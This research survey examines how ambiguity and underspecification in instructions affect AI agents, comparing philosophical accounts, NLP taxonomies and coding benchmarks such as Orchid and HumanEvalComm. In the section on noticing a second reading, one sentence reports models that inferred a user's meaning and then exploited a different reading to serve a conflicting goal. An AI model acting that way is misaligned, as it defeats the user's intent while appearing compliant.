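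Beyer likes Borg's distinction but doubts that it gives a sentence about cutting the sun a complete literal meaning. Beyer argues that if John set off an explosion that broke the sun in half, he would have severed its mass without cutting it. Beyer also compares "Bill opened his hand" with "Bill opened the door". Opening a hand is a bodily movement, while opening a door is a more complex action that involves one, and Beyer sees no single type of action that the verb could stand for in both. These objections weaken the claim that every grammatical sentence has a complete literal meaning. They are less effective against the claim that ordinary instructions have one, because those concern things like lawns and accounts, for which there are established practices.

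Borg (2017) argues in *Explanatory roles for minimal content* that literal meaning also determines what a speaker is strictly answerable for, which is hard to explain without it. Someone who says "Jack got married and had two children", knowing that the children were born before the wedding, misleads the hearer but can protest that the words were true. Borg also cites the American case *Smith v. United States* (1993), in which Smith had tried to trade a gun for drugs. A statute imposed an extra five years on anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. The Supreme Court held that Smith had used a firearm, because Congress had not written that the use had to be as a weapon. The Court granted that even scratching one's head with a gun might be a "use", but the statute wouldn't punish it because it doesn't further the crime.

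The dispute affects how to understand the compliance set, the set of all results that satisfy one reading of an instruction. If Borg is right, the words alone define an enormous set, which may well include a lawn that someone has hacked at with a knife. If Searle is right, the words define a set only once somebody supplies ordinary assumptions, and that set is smaller but still leaves many choices open. *Semantic content and utterance context* (Borg and Fisher, 2021) places five current theories on a spectrum between these positions and notes that even minimalists accept that speakers often communicate more than the literal content. On either view, a gardener can understand English well and still not know how short the owner likes the lawn.

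### Four kinds of gap

The choices that a settled reading leaves open call for different kinds of answer:

- A *goal* gap leaves open what the result is for. "Archive the accounts" may be a way to free storage space, in which case the agent can delete bulky attachments, or to preserve evidence for an audit, in which case it must keep everything.
- A *constraint* gap leaves out a limit that the work must respect even if it achieves the goal. Perhaps the reports contain bank details, which company rules forbid anyone to send by ordinary email.
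- A *quality standard* gap leaves open how good is good enough. The user may tolerate a report that misses one error in a hundred, or may not.
- A *preference* gap leaves open which of several sound results the user would like best, such as a list in order of customer name or of amount owed.

A user can prefer one result and still accept another. A user who would have preferred the list sorted by amount owed, but reads the other version without complaint, has lost a little convenience. The task is underspecified in the sense defined earlier only if the preference is strong enough for the user to send the report back.

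The same missing detail can also belong to different categories in different companies. A cut-off for "old" is a constraint if the law sets a retention period, and a preference if the user just likes round numbers. Goals probably matter most, because an agent that knows what a report is for can often guess its contents, format and required accuracy, but can infer much less about the goal from the format.

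### Where the answer is

Closing a gap also depends on where the answer can be found. The user may know it and not have written it down. It may be in the project's files, records or behaviour, whether or not the user knows about it. Or it may not exist yet, because the user has never decided. Any of the four gaps can occur in any of these places:

| | The user knows | The project's records show | Nobody has decided |
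|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | The managers are going to phone these customers | A calendar entry says that an audit starts on Monday | Whether the company will eventually delete the accounts |
| **Constraint** | The director wants to see the reports first | A policy keeps disputed accounts out of the archive | Whether managers may forward the reports |
| **Quality standard** | A wrong balance would be embarrassing, a misspelt name would not | Last year's reports match the ledger to the cent | How many unchecked accounts are too many |
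| **Preference** | One page, no charts | All earlier reports are spreadsheets | Which order of columns is easiest to read |

An agent can fill the gaps in the first column by asking the user and those in the second by looking, but neither method works reliably for the third. A user who has never thought about the order of a report's columns will either say that it doesn't matter or invent an answer, and may change that answer after seeing the report. Showing the user a draft, or two drafts to choose between, is likely to work better than asking.

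Recanati's disagreement with Searle bears on the difference between the first and third columns. Searle thinks that intentions depend on background assumptions just as sentences do. Recanati objects that a speaker who wants the grass mown and one who wants it sliced are giving different orders, even if they use the same words. What would satisfy an intention is part of the intention, so it can't change unless the intention does. That seems right about mowing and slicing, where the speaker has one of them in mind, but it doesn't follow that the speaker has an intention about every detail. The owner of the lawn may have no view about whether to mow in stripes until the gardener asks.

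Liu and colleagues compare tests of AI agents partly by where the missing information is. In one group of tests, a simulated user has all the requirements and the agent has to ask for them. In another, the user's intent takes shape during the conversation. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues put every unstated requirement in the project, where the agent can find it by reading code and records or by running experiments.

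### Stated, inferred and true requirements

The main example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's request logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the response has been lost. A module that simply resubmits the payment will charge many customers twice.

Liu and colleagues describe the finished project as a state $x$, which covers its code, its data and how it behaves when it runs. The true requirements are a set $R=\{q_1,\dots,q_n\}$. Each $q_i(x)$ is 1 if the project meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is the product

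$$U(x;R)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i(x),$$

which is 1 only when the project meets every requirement. In a simplified version of the shop, let $q_1$ be that an order goes through despite a timeout, and $q_2$ that the shop charges each order exactly once. The simple retry module scores $1\times 0=0$. Fixing the timeouts earns no partial credit.

The user doesn't have direct access to $R$. At round $k$ of the conversation, the user has an understanding of the task, $\tilde R_k$, which may be incomplete or mistaken. The first instruction states $\tilde R_0$, and the difference between $\tilde R_0$ and $R$ is the *specification gap*. In the shop, $\tilde R_0$ lacks $q_2$ and includes a requirement that isn't in $R$, that the module should pay again. An agent that checks whether the first payment went through, and pays again only if it didn't, departs from the literal wording and gives the user a working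 checkout.

The agent has its own estimate, the inferred requirements $\hat R_t$, which it can revise at every step $t$. Liu and colleagues identify two ways for missing requirements to enter this estimate. One is through the user, who sees a consequence of the agent's submitted work, such as a customer paying twice. The user then revises their understanding from $\tilde R_k$ to $\tilde R_{k+1}$ and writes a new instruction, from which the agent learns what was missing.

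The agent can also revise its estimate before a bad delivery. At each step, it can use everything it has done and observed so far to choose its next action and update $\hat R_t$ to $\hat R_{t+1}$. If it opens the request logs, for example, it can add $q_2$ to $\hat R$ before any customer has paid twice. An agent that executes the instruction literally keeps $\hat R_t=\tilde R_k$ for the whole round, so it can learn only from the user's corrections. Liu and colleagues call an agent *outcome aligned* when it delivers a state with $U(x;R)=1$ while the stated requirements are still incomplete.

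It seems better for the acceptable set to include only results that the user would accept after learning their consequences, rather than everything that pleases the user at delivery. The shop's owner might be delighted with the simple retry module on Monday but furious on Tuesday, when customers start to complain. Excluding such results brings the acceptable set close to the set of states where $U(x;R)=1$.

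The match isn't perfect, because the project fixes $R$ before the agent starts. That works for double charges, but not for things that nobody has decided. A product of ones and zeros also can't express a mild preference, since a project either meets a requirement or fails it. The definitions therefore fit goals, constraints and quality standards that are settled, but fit the right-hand column of the table poorly.

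### Counting what is open

Information theory can express the two sources of uncertainty as a sum. Let $u$ be the instruction, $L$ the reading the user meant and $Y$ the result the user wants. *Entropy*, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. For $n$ equally likely possibilities it equals $\log_2 n$, so eight possibilities give 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out.

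The probability that the user meant reading $l$ and wants result $y$ is the probability of the reading times the probability of the result given that reading:

$$p(l,y\mid u)=p(l\mid u)\,p(y\mid l,u).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging the negative of each side over all readings and results gives

$$H(L,Y\mid u)=H(L\mid u)+H(Y\mid L,u).$$

The first term on the right is uncertainty about what the sentence means, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the meaning is known.

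The company email about old accounts had twelve readings. If they were equally likely, the first term would be $\log_2 12\approx 3.6$ bits. Even after the reading was settled, six things were still open: the purpose of the reports, the cut-off for "old", the source of the data, the format, the standard of quality and whether anyone must approve the archiving. If each has three equally likely options, independent of the others, there are $3^6=729$ possible results, and the second term is $\log_2 729\approx 9.5$ bits. The total is about 13.1 bits.

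These numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate the counting. If each open choice had two options instead of three, the second term would fall to 6 bits. If the context made one reading 90% likely and the other eleven shared the remaining 10% equally, the first term would fall to about 0.8 bits. Knowing the company's habits would reduce the second term in the same way.

Even with realistic probabilities, a raw count of results would mislead, because the user meant only one of the readings but may be equally happy with many members of the compliance set. Suppose that the user cares about the cut-off and the approval and is happy to leave the other four choices to the agent. Then $3^4=81$ of the 729 results are acceptable. The agent needs only two answers, which have nine possible combinations, so it is missing $\log_2 9\approx 3.2$ bits. That is less than the 3.6 bits for the readings,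 although the instruction and its compliance set haven't changed.

Bits also don't measure how much harm a mistake would do. If "accounts" is equally likely to mean logins or customer records, settling which one is meant takes one bit. Choosing between two equally likely column orders also takes one bit, but only a mistake about "accounts" could lock people out of their computers.

The definition by Kobalczyk and colleagues, on which a task is ambiguous when more solutions meet the stated requirements than are correct, copes well with choices the user doesn't care about, because the set of correct solutions can be as large as it needs to be. But it pools the solutions whatever the reason they are there. For an instruction with several readings, the solutions compatible with the words are the union of all the compliance sets,

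$$\bigcup_{r}C(r),$$

and nothing in the union records which reading a solution came from. An agent that knows only this set can't tell whether to ask what a word means or to look up a policy.

### Is every gap an ambiguity in some word?

Someone might object that the pooling is harmless because there is only one problem. A "summary" may be a paragraph or ten pages, so we could say that the word has a short sense and a long sense, and treat every other gap the same way. Task underspecification would then be lexical ambiguity that dictionaries don't list.

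Linguists' tests suggest that "summary" isn't ambiguous between a short summary and a long one. "Ann wrote a summary, and so did Bob" is true if Ann wrote a paragraph and Bob wrote ten pages, so length isn't part of the word's sense. Beyer applies a related test of Searle's, which merges two sentences into one. "Bill opened the hand and the door" sounds fine to Beyer, which suggests that "opened" isn't ambiguous, though the actions differ greatly. "Ann's paragraph and Bob's ten pages are both summaries" also sounds fine.

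Such tests may too readily indicate a single meaning. Cappelen and Lepore use a similar one and conclude that "tall" means the same thing when people apply it to Mount Everest, a basketball player and a skyscraper, though they admit that most of their colleagues find this absurd. But we don't have to rely on these tests alone to classify most gaps, because they don't belong to any particular word. For example, the instruction "archive them" may leave out that the director has to approve the archiving. If that made "archive" ambiguous, the word would need one sense that includes the director's approval and another that doesn't. It would also gain a third when the company transferred the decision to the finance department, even though changing an approval rule doesn't change what English words mean.

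If the objector accepted all these extra senses, they would have to separate the senses that any competent speaker knows from those that only someone with access to the company's rules could discover, which is the same as the original distinction.

Some cases lie on the border between ambiguity and underspecification. Huang discusses an example by the philosopher Charles Travis in which the owner of a red-leaved Japanese maple paints its leaves green. "The leaves are green" seems true when the owner says it to an ordinary visitor and false when the owner says it to a botanist who needs naturally green leaves. Christopher Kennedy and Louise McNally argue that "green" has two senses here, since it comes in degrees when it describes how leaves look but not when it is used in the botanical sense. Delia Belleri replies with the example of a white vase under a green light. "The vase is green" is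 true for a boy who wants something that looks green to test a pair of colour-changing glasses, and false for his sister, who wants a green object to take to a party. Both children care about how things look, so Kennedy and McNally's two senses don't explain the difference. An agent picking out "the green items" from a catalogue could face either problem, and linguists would disagree about what to call it.

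Whether scope differences are ambiguities is also open to dispute. Bach suspects that sentences such as "A few arsonists destroyed many buildings" don't have two readings, and just leave open whether the arsonists acted together, unless grammar has a level of structure that marks the difference. If the same were true of "every manager" and "a report", the company email would have eight readings instead of twelve: two senses of "accounts", times two places for "with errors", times two referents for "them". (The number doesn't halve, because only four of the twelve readings had the managers sharing a report.) Picking one reading would then take 3 bits of information instead of 3.6. The agent would still have to find out whether the managers share a report, but this would be a seventh choice left open by a settled reading, in addition to the existing six.

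## What existing taxonomies of ambiguity cover

Researchers who test AI systems have to put every unclear request in a category before they can count it, while linguists can leave borderline cases undecided. The AI researchers have published about a dozen lists of categories for this purpose, and nearly all use the word "ambiguity". Some lists classify the different meanings a sentence can have, and others classify the details a user might leave out of a task. So when researchers report that ambiguity makes a system fail, the cause may be double meanings, missing details or both.

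Most of the papers give examples, so readers can check what a category contains. The identity test ("and so did Bob") helps with this, as does asking whether an agent that knew the intended reading would know what to do.

### Lists that start from sentences

*A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes eleven types of ambiguity for *natural language inference*, a task in which a system decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Four of the types, lexical, syntactic, scopal and coreferential, appear in the company email about old accounts. Most of the others also concern sentences that can be read in more than one way. "Peter walked his dog, and Dan did, too" is elliptical, because Dan may have walked Peter's dog or his own. "I paid for the same car" has a type/token ambiguity, because it could mean the same model or the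 same vehicle. A user who tells an agent to send "the same spreadsheet" as last month could mean last month's file or a new one with the same layout.

The collective/distributive type is less clearly a kind of ambiguity. "Jenny and Zoe solved the puzzle" could describe joint or separate work, but "Jenny and Zoe solved the puzzle, and so did Ann and Bob" sounds fine even if the first pair worked together and the second pair apart. That supports Bach's suspicion that such sentences have one meaning and leave the manner open. The implicative type is doubtful for another reason. "Some gems in this box are fake" suggests that others are real, but a speaker can add "in fact, they all are" without contradiction. "Not all" therefore looks like a Gricean implicature rather than part of a second reading.

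*From Modal to Multimodal Ambiguities* (Caschera, Ferri and Grifoni, 2017) describes an older list by Berry and colleagues from requirements engineering, the study of how to write down what software should do. Its four classes are lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic ambiguity. The classes overlap, and unclear reference counts as both semantic and pragmatic. One subclass of syntactic ambiguity, misleadingly called "gap", covers omitted words rather than missing information. For example, "Perot knows a richer man than Trump" can mean that the man is richer than Trump, or that he is richer than any man Trump knows.

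*From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) uses the same four headings to combine three earlier taxonomies for inference data. Jiang and de Marneffe developed one of these to explain why human annotators disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. Its lexical type already groups words that have several senses with words that are merely underspecified. It also has a type for inferences that are plausible but not certain, where two annotators can read both sentences the same way and disagree only about what is likely.

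Jiang and de Marneffe attribute some disagreements between annotators to the labelling guidelines. The guidelines may not specify, for example, whether annotators should assume that two sentences are about the same person. This is task underspecification in instructions to people rather than to an AI system. Jayaweera and Dorr recognise the problem but set it aside, because they want to study the language and clearer guidelines would fix the problem.

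### Lists that start from questions

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked workers to find every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. The paper sorts a sample of 100 questions into six overlapping types of ambiguity, most commonly in event references (39%), properties (27%) and entity references (23%).

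"How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" contains an ambiguous entity reference because two American football players have that name. The example for properties is a question about how many episodes are in a season of *Seven Deadly Sins*, which has 25 or 26 depending on whether a bonus episode counts. This question is ambiguous even if each word has only one sense, because it doesn't specify how to count episodes.

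The number of answers is thus a poor guide to the number of readings. If both men had made the same number of sacks, the question about Clay Matthews would have a single answer and still be ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that a question can also have several answers without being ambiguous. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, which are all true at once. The paper calls a question ambiguous only if some of its valid answers can't be true together on one interpretation, and so reclassifies 206 of Min and colleagues' questions as unambiguous. This test is better than counting answers, but it doesn't isolate double meanings. The question about *Seven Deadly Sins* would presumably still count as ambiguous, because a season can't have both 25 and 26 episodes.

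Guo and colleagues made a similar list for Abg-CoQA, a collection of questions about short stories. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) summarises its four types: coreference, time, events and the kind of answer wanted. "What is his name?" has two readings if the story mentions a husband and a son. "What was everyone doing?" has one reading in a story about an accident, but doesn't specify whether the answer should describe the time before or after the accident.

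*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) collects about 12,000 queries from existing datasets and sorts the ambiguous ones into three categories. *Linguistic ambiguity* covers words with several meanings and unclear pronouns. *Aleatoric output* covers well-formed queries that omit information the answer depends on, such as a person, time or place. *Epistemic misalignment* covers queries that conflict with the model's knowledge or seem to contradict themselves. The paper classifies 3,283 of the 5,782 ambiguous queries (57%) as aleatoric output and only 1,215 (21%) as linguistic ambiguity, although these shares depend on which datasets it drew from.

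The first two headings overlap. Zhang and colleagues file "When did he land on the moon?" under linguistic ambiguity because "he" could refer to several people. They file "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" under missing time, but that question is also referentially ambiguous, since "the World Cup" could refer to any of many tournaments.

The paper's example of a contradiction is a case of missing information. The model has to label sentences X or Y according to a hidden category. A sentence about a critic in a restaurant is labelled X, one about a butterfly in a river is labelled Y, and the model must label one about a boar in a theatre. The two labels don't conflict, but the user hasn't given enough information to tell whether the category is humans or indoor places. The boar is indoors but not human, so its label depends on which category the user meant.

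*Clarifying Ambiguities* (Tang, Soulier and Guigue, 2025) sorts queries into three types by what a search system should do about them. *Semantic* queries need an interpretation, *specify* queries need more detail, and *generalize* queries are narrower than what the user wants to know.

### Lists that start from tasks

*HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) rewrites 164 short programming problems to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, terms taken from requirements engineering. One problem asks for a function that returns a list "with elements incremented by 1". The ambiguous version has "incremented by a number" instead. "Ann incremented the list by a number, and so did Bob" is natural if Ann added 1 and Bob added 5, so the phrase has one reading and leaves the amount open. The incomplete version stops after "incremented", which leaves out the same amount. The difference is that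 only the ambiguous version keeps the worked examples, where [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4], so an agent can find the amount there.

Wu and Fard found it very hard to write descriptions ambiguous enough to call for a question, because the examples usually settled the meaning. They therefore mixed in some wrong information, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)". That phrase also has only one reading, which is that either order will do. Treating its "or" as an ambiguity reverses Poesio's disjunction fallacy, which is to treat two readings as an "or".

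In one case that combined the changes, Wu and Fard paired "incremented by a number" with examples that add 2, and labelled the result both ambiguous and inconsistent. But the description and the examples are consistent, because adding 2 is adding a number. A function that adds 2 does what the user asked for but doesn't meet the original problem's requirements.

*ClarEval*, by Li, Wu and Chang (2026), has categories for missing goals, missing premises and ambiguous terminology. For the last, a language model replaced precise terms with loose ones, turning "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" into "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'". But "organize" seems to be general rather than ambiguous, because "Ann organized her list, and so did Bob" is true if Ann sorted hers and Bob grouped his. Li, Wu and Chang approve of a model that asked whether to sort in ascending or descending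 order. The question was sensible, but the original instruction didn't give the order either, so the loose word didn't cause the omission.

Closest to the linguists' categories is Orchid, a set of 1,304 programming tasks by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. Each task has a lexical, a syntactic, a semantic and a "vagueness" variant. A variant counts as ambiguous only if it has two plausible interpretations, $I$ and $I'$, that call for different programs:

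$$\exists x:\ F_I(x)\neq F_{I'}(x),$$

where $F_I(x)$ is the output that interpretation $I$ requires for input $x$. The condition excludes differences that wouldn't affect the program. It can't separate double meanings from missing details, though, since two guesses at a missing detail also produce different programs.

Some of Orchid's examples are good cases of linguistic ambiguity. A "pattern" in text can be a literal string or, to programmers, a formula that matches many strings. "Remove duplicate occurrences" turns [1, 2, 2, 3] into [1, 3] if every copy is a duplicate, and into [1, 2, 3] if only the extra copies are. Yang and colleagues classify the second example as semantic ambiguity, though "duplicate" seems to have two senses here, which would make the ambiguity lexical.

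One taxonomy's example of syntactic ambiguity is "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it." The explanation given is that "it" could be the sorted list or the original, but that is an ambiguity of reference, not of how the words group. Settling the reference wouldn't help much, because both lists contain the same elements and the instruction doesn't specify what order to return them in.

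Yang and colleagues use "vagueness" to mean the omission of necessary details, not the blurred boundary of a word like "old". Their example removes the word "odd" from a request for the product of the *odd* digits of a number. The resulting instruction is clear and complete, but it describes a different task. For 3526, the correct answer is now 180, and no careful reader would arrive at the 15 that the user wanted. Pu and colleagues anticipate this problem in LHAW, their collection of long office and programming tasks with information removed. If the removal turns a request into a different but valid one, they classify it as a "new task" and discard it.

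*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,131 obstacles that annotators planted in 300 programming and database tasks: 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictory information. One ambiguous request is to handle part of a software version number "appropriately", when a programmer could reasonably remove it, convert it to a standard form or pass it to other code. "Appropriately" has one meaning, but the user hasn't said which of these would be appropriate.

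Other examples could easily fit a different category. "Overcrowded", as a description of schools, is classed as missing information because nobody has defined it, while "early days of the platform" is classed as ambiguous because it could cover almost any period. Both are vague expressions without a cut-off. Similarly, a task with seven similar rating columns, any of which might be the "overall" rating, is classed as missing information, but a "dominance rating" that could be any of several columns is classed as ambiguous. Two requirements, one to update the screen whenever a default country changes and the other to ignore most such changes, are also listed under ambiguous requests, although they seem to conflict.

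Real contradictions are a separate problem. A request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric has one reading, and no result satisfies it. The compliance set $C(r)$ is therefore empty, and $C(r)\subseteq A$ holds trivially because the empty set is a subset of every set. The request is neither ambiguous nor underspecified by the definitions used here, but the agent still can't carry it out.

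### The categories side by side

The table sorts each category by its definition and examples together. "Both" means that the category mixes the two problems or that its status is disputed.

| Source | Built on | Readings | Gaps | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linguistic definitions, with sentence pairs as examples | Lexical, syntactic, scopal, elliptical, presuppositional, idiomatic, coreferential, generic/non-generic, type/token | | Collective/distributive, implicative | |
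| Jayaweera and Dorr | Three earlier lists for inference data | Syntactic | | Lexical, semantic, pragmatic | |
| Berry and colleagues, in Caschera and colleagues | Linguistics, for software requirements | Lexical, syntactic, semantic, pragmatic | | | |
| Min and colleagues | 100 search questions | Entity references | Properties, answer types | Event references, time-dependency | Multiple sub-questions |
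| Guo and colleagues (Abg-CoQA) | Questions about stories | Coreference | Time-dependency, answer types, events | | |
| Zhang and colleagues | Queries from existing datasets | Lexical, semantic | Whom, where, contradiction | When, what | Unfamiliar |
| Tang and colleagues | Earlier lists for search queries | Semantic | Specify | | Generalize |
| Lee and colleagues | 4,703 queries | | Open unambiguous | Surface-detectable, knowledge-dependent | Closed unambiguous |
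| Wu and Fard | 164 programming problems | | Incompleteness | Ambiguity | Inconsistency |
| Li, Wu and Chang | 750 programming problems | | Missing goal, missing premises, ambiguous terminology | | |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,304 programming tasks | Lexical, syntactic, semantic | Vagueness | | |
| Trinh and colleagues | 300 programming and database tasks | | | Missing, ambiguous | Contradictory |
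| Pu and colleagues | Agents' failures on 33 office tasks | | Goal, constraint | Input, context | |

Several of these placements are judgment calls. For example, "Use the latest dataset" could go under readings if the user has a particular dataset in mind that the description fails to identify, or under gaps if the user hasn't chosen one.

### Quality standards and preferences

The taxonomies that start from sentences have no category for quality standards or preferences, because their annotators only have to judge whether an inference is valid, not whether it is good enough to send to a manager.

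Questions about facts leave only slightly more room for uncertainty about what the user wants. Min and colleagues ask whether "who sings" a song calls for the group or its lead singer, which depends on what kind of answer would satisfy the user. Zhang and colleagues go furthest, with a "whom" category that includes "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", which doesn't say what the mother likes.

The request for gifts is probably unambiguous by Lee and colleagues' test, since a scarf and a novel can both be good suggestions. They classify the question "How should I organize my desk?" as "open unambiguous". This label seems to describe the language correctly, but it doesn't indicate whether the user will like the answer. The category includes some requests for which any sensible answer will do and others for which the user would reject most sensible answers.

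Pu and colleagues' list covers quality better. Its goals category has a subcategory for acceptance, meaning the criteria for success, and its constraints category has one for precision, such as the number of decimal places. Preferences are harder to find in the list. In one task, the user wants a spreadsheet's header cells in a particular sky blue and the text centred. These are surely matters of taste, but Pu and colleagues classify them as constraints because the original task stated them as requirements.

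Trinh and colleagues exclude mild preferences. Each of their obstacles must have a single exact resolution, and a wrong guess must leave the work wrong or unusable, not just less polished. This rule makes scoring reliable, but it also excludes anything nobody has decided yet, such as which column order is easiest to read. Yang and colleagues leave out pragmatic ambiguity on the grounds that unstated intentions and assumptions rarely matter when specifying a single function. That may be true, but they often matter in office work.

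### Where the company email would go

The email about old accounts contains one ambiguity of each linguistic type, so it can show whether the task-based lists keep the types apart. Pu and colleagues' list would scatter them:

- "Accounts" might go under context, as a term the agent needs to know, or under input, as a question of which records to use.
- "With errors" would be a constraint if it limits which accounts to include, and part of the goal if it describes the contents of the report.
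- The choice between one shared report and several would belong to the goal.
- "Them" would go under context, where Pu and colleagues list unclear referents.

The labels describe which part of the job each problem affects, which may be useful to an agent. But problems of the same linguistic type can have different labels. "Run analysis on the customer table" appears under input and "Send the report to the team" under context, though both contain a description that could refer to more than one thing.

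Wu and Fard's list and Trinh and colleagues' list would both put all four problems under ambiguity. Only "accounts" fits naturally into *ClarEval*'categories. Orchid comes closest to separating the four problems. It would put "accounts" under lexical ambiguity, the managers' reports under semantic ambiguity, and both "with errors" and "them" under syntactic ambiguity. A researcher could not use any of the five taxonomies to report separate results for all four linguistic types.

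### Sorting for repair

These lists are defensible because they were meant to help build better systems, not to settle questions in linguistics. Li and colleagues state that their eleven types needn't satisfy every linguistic theory. They chose types that pose different challenges for a system and are easy to turn into test items. Pu and colleagues started from what was missing when agents failed, rather than from a set of categories.

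Tang and colleagues make the most developed case for classifying ambiguities by how to resolve them. They argue that earlier types overlap and are too specific to help a model write a clarifying question. In their view, all of these types call for either working out which interpretation the user meant or getting more detail. Their aims are purely practical, but this division nearly matches the linguists' distinction between linguistic ambiguity and task underspecification.

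Their third category, *generalize*, fits neither. Someone who searches for "mirror effect in small room" may want advice on interior design, in which case more detail about mirrors would make the results worse. The acceptable set includes responses outside the compliance set because the user has asked for something narrower than what they need.

The defence works well for the finer distinctions. An agent that asks "Should I archive the accounts or the reports?" gets the same answer whether its designers call the problem referential or syntactic. Classifying "the team" under context also makes sense if the agent can resolve the ambiguity by learning how the company is organised.

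A taxonomy meant to guide repair should group problems that have the same remedy, but some of these taxonomies don't. Trinh and colleagues put the "overall" rating and the "dominance" rating in separate categories, although the remedy for both is to ask which column the user means. Wu and Fard count both "incremented by a number" and "descendingly or ascendingly" as ambiguity, although an agent can resolve the first by reading the examples and may have to ask the user about the second.

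The defence also doesn't cover the scores researchers publish for each category, because readers will take the labels at face value. Judging by the examples, scores for "ambiguity" in *HumanEvalComm*, "ambiguous terminology" in *ClarEval* and "vagueness" in Orchid are mostly evidence about missing or altered requirements. Scores for Orchid's other three categories are better evidence about linguistic ambiguity, but people checked every variant for only 328 of the 1,304 tasks, and one published example is the sorted-list task, where the meaning of "it" doesn't affect which elements the program should return.

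## Experiments that reword short tasks

Researchers can measure how much an unclear instruction worsens results by taking a clear instruction, deliberately making it unclear and comparing the results. They have mostly done this with short programming tasks, because tests can show whether a program works. Other experiments check only whether a model notices that a sentence has more than one reading.

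### Noticing a second reading

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs. In about a third of the pairs, one sentence can be read in ways that change whether it supports or contradicts the other. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" may break bad news or express a worry. When people labelled the ambiguous pairs, their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.67 when the pairs were rewritten to allow only one reading, so most of the disagreement came from the ambiguity of the sentences. Judges accepted 32% of the rewrites that GPT-4 produced, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

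Wildenburg and colleagues tested whether models could tell the underspecified sentences in DUST from their more specific versions. They labelled each pair correctly in one prompt and the wrong way round in another, then checked which prompt the model assigned the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and the best model, Mistral, scored 74%. In a second test, the models interpreted the underspecified sentences with little sign of uncertainty. Since most DUST sentences lack a detail and have only one reading, both results are mainly about underspecification.

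Small models were still poor at spotting ambiguity in 2025. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) asked four of them whether sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope" were ambiguous. The models were right 36% to 53% of the time on this kind of attachment ambiguity. Gemma, which scored highest, answered "yes" for nearly every sentence, though only about half were ambiguous.

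The labels in that test are debatable. "The man saw the woman with the dress" counts as unambiguous because nobody sees with a dress, so a model that calls it ambiguous on grammatical grounds is marked wrong. Karamolegkou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity that picked out the ambiguous versions of the telescope sentence about 90% of the time. This suggests the models had information that their answers didn't use. But the classifiers were given only 142 versions of one sentence, and may just have learned which objects people can look through.

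Models seem to share English speakers' preferences about scope. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) compares the two on sentences like "A child climbed every tree". Both tend towards the *surface* reading, which takes "a" and "every" in the order they appear, so that a single child climbed all the trees. In "Email every manager a report", the surface order gives the weak reading, on which different managers may get different reports. An agent with this preference might choose a reading without detecting the ambiguity. Larger models can handle both readings when given a conflicting goal. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) found that some correctly inferred what a user meant and then acted on a different reading that served the conflicting goal.

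Models handle ambiguity better when they reason before answering. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) reports that open models often missed the alternative meanings in a set of 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences, but that reasoning models did better. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) concerns words like "this" and "here", which refer to different things in different situations. In its main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rises from 0.44 to 0.86 (out of 1) with reasoning switched on. Gemini 3 Pro scores at least 0.94 and Claude Opus 4.6 at least 0.98, though Opus was also used to write the test, which may have raised its score.

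*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports similarly high scores for finding ambiguities planted in business tasks. Between 88% and 96% of the ambiguities that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro named were actually in the tasks. However, the models were told to find exactly three per task, while an agent at work doesn't know how many ambiguities an instruction contains, if any.

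### Four versions of each task

An ambiguity that nobody notices may do no harm, if the model happens to take the intended reading. Orchid, a set of 1,304 programming tasks by Yang and colleagues, measures how much harm ambiguity does. A model writes five programs for the original wording of each task and five for each of its four rewordings (lexical, syntactic, semantic and "vagueness", here called omitted detail), and all the programs for a task are scored with the same tests. Using the same tasks for every type of ambiguity keeps one type from looking worse just because its tasks were harder.

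A parser first removed worked examples and code, and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the rewordings. It also checked whether each rewording sounded natural and would lead to different programs, and it could try up to five times. People then spent more than 246 hours checking and repairing the rewordings of 328 tasks. Half of these tasks came from HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, and half from BigCodeBench, on which models score lower. People did not check the rewordings of the other 976 tasks, all from BigCodeBench.

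The main measure is *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt passes all of a task's tests. It fell by 7.22 percentage points on average across the six models. The table gives the results for the hand-checked tasks, with HumanEval before the slash and BigCodeBench after it.

| Model | Original pass@1 (%) | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Omitted detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 33.66 / 6.22 | −4.39 / −1.34 | −2.93 / −1.34 | −2.32 / −1.59 | −7.07 / −0.49 |
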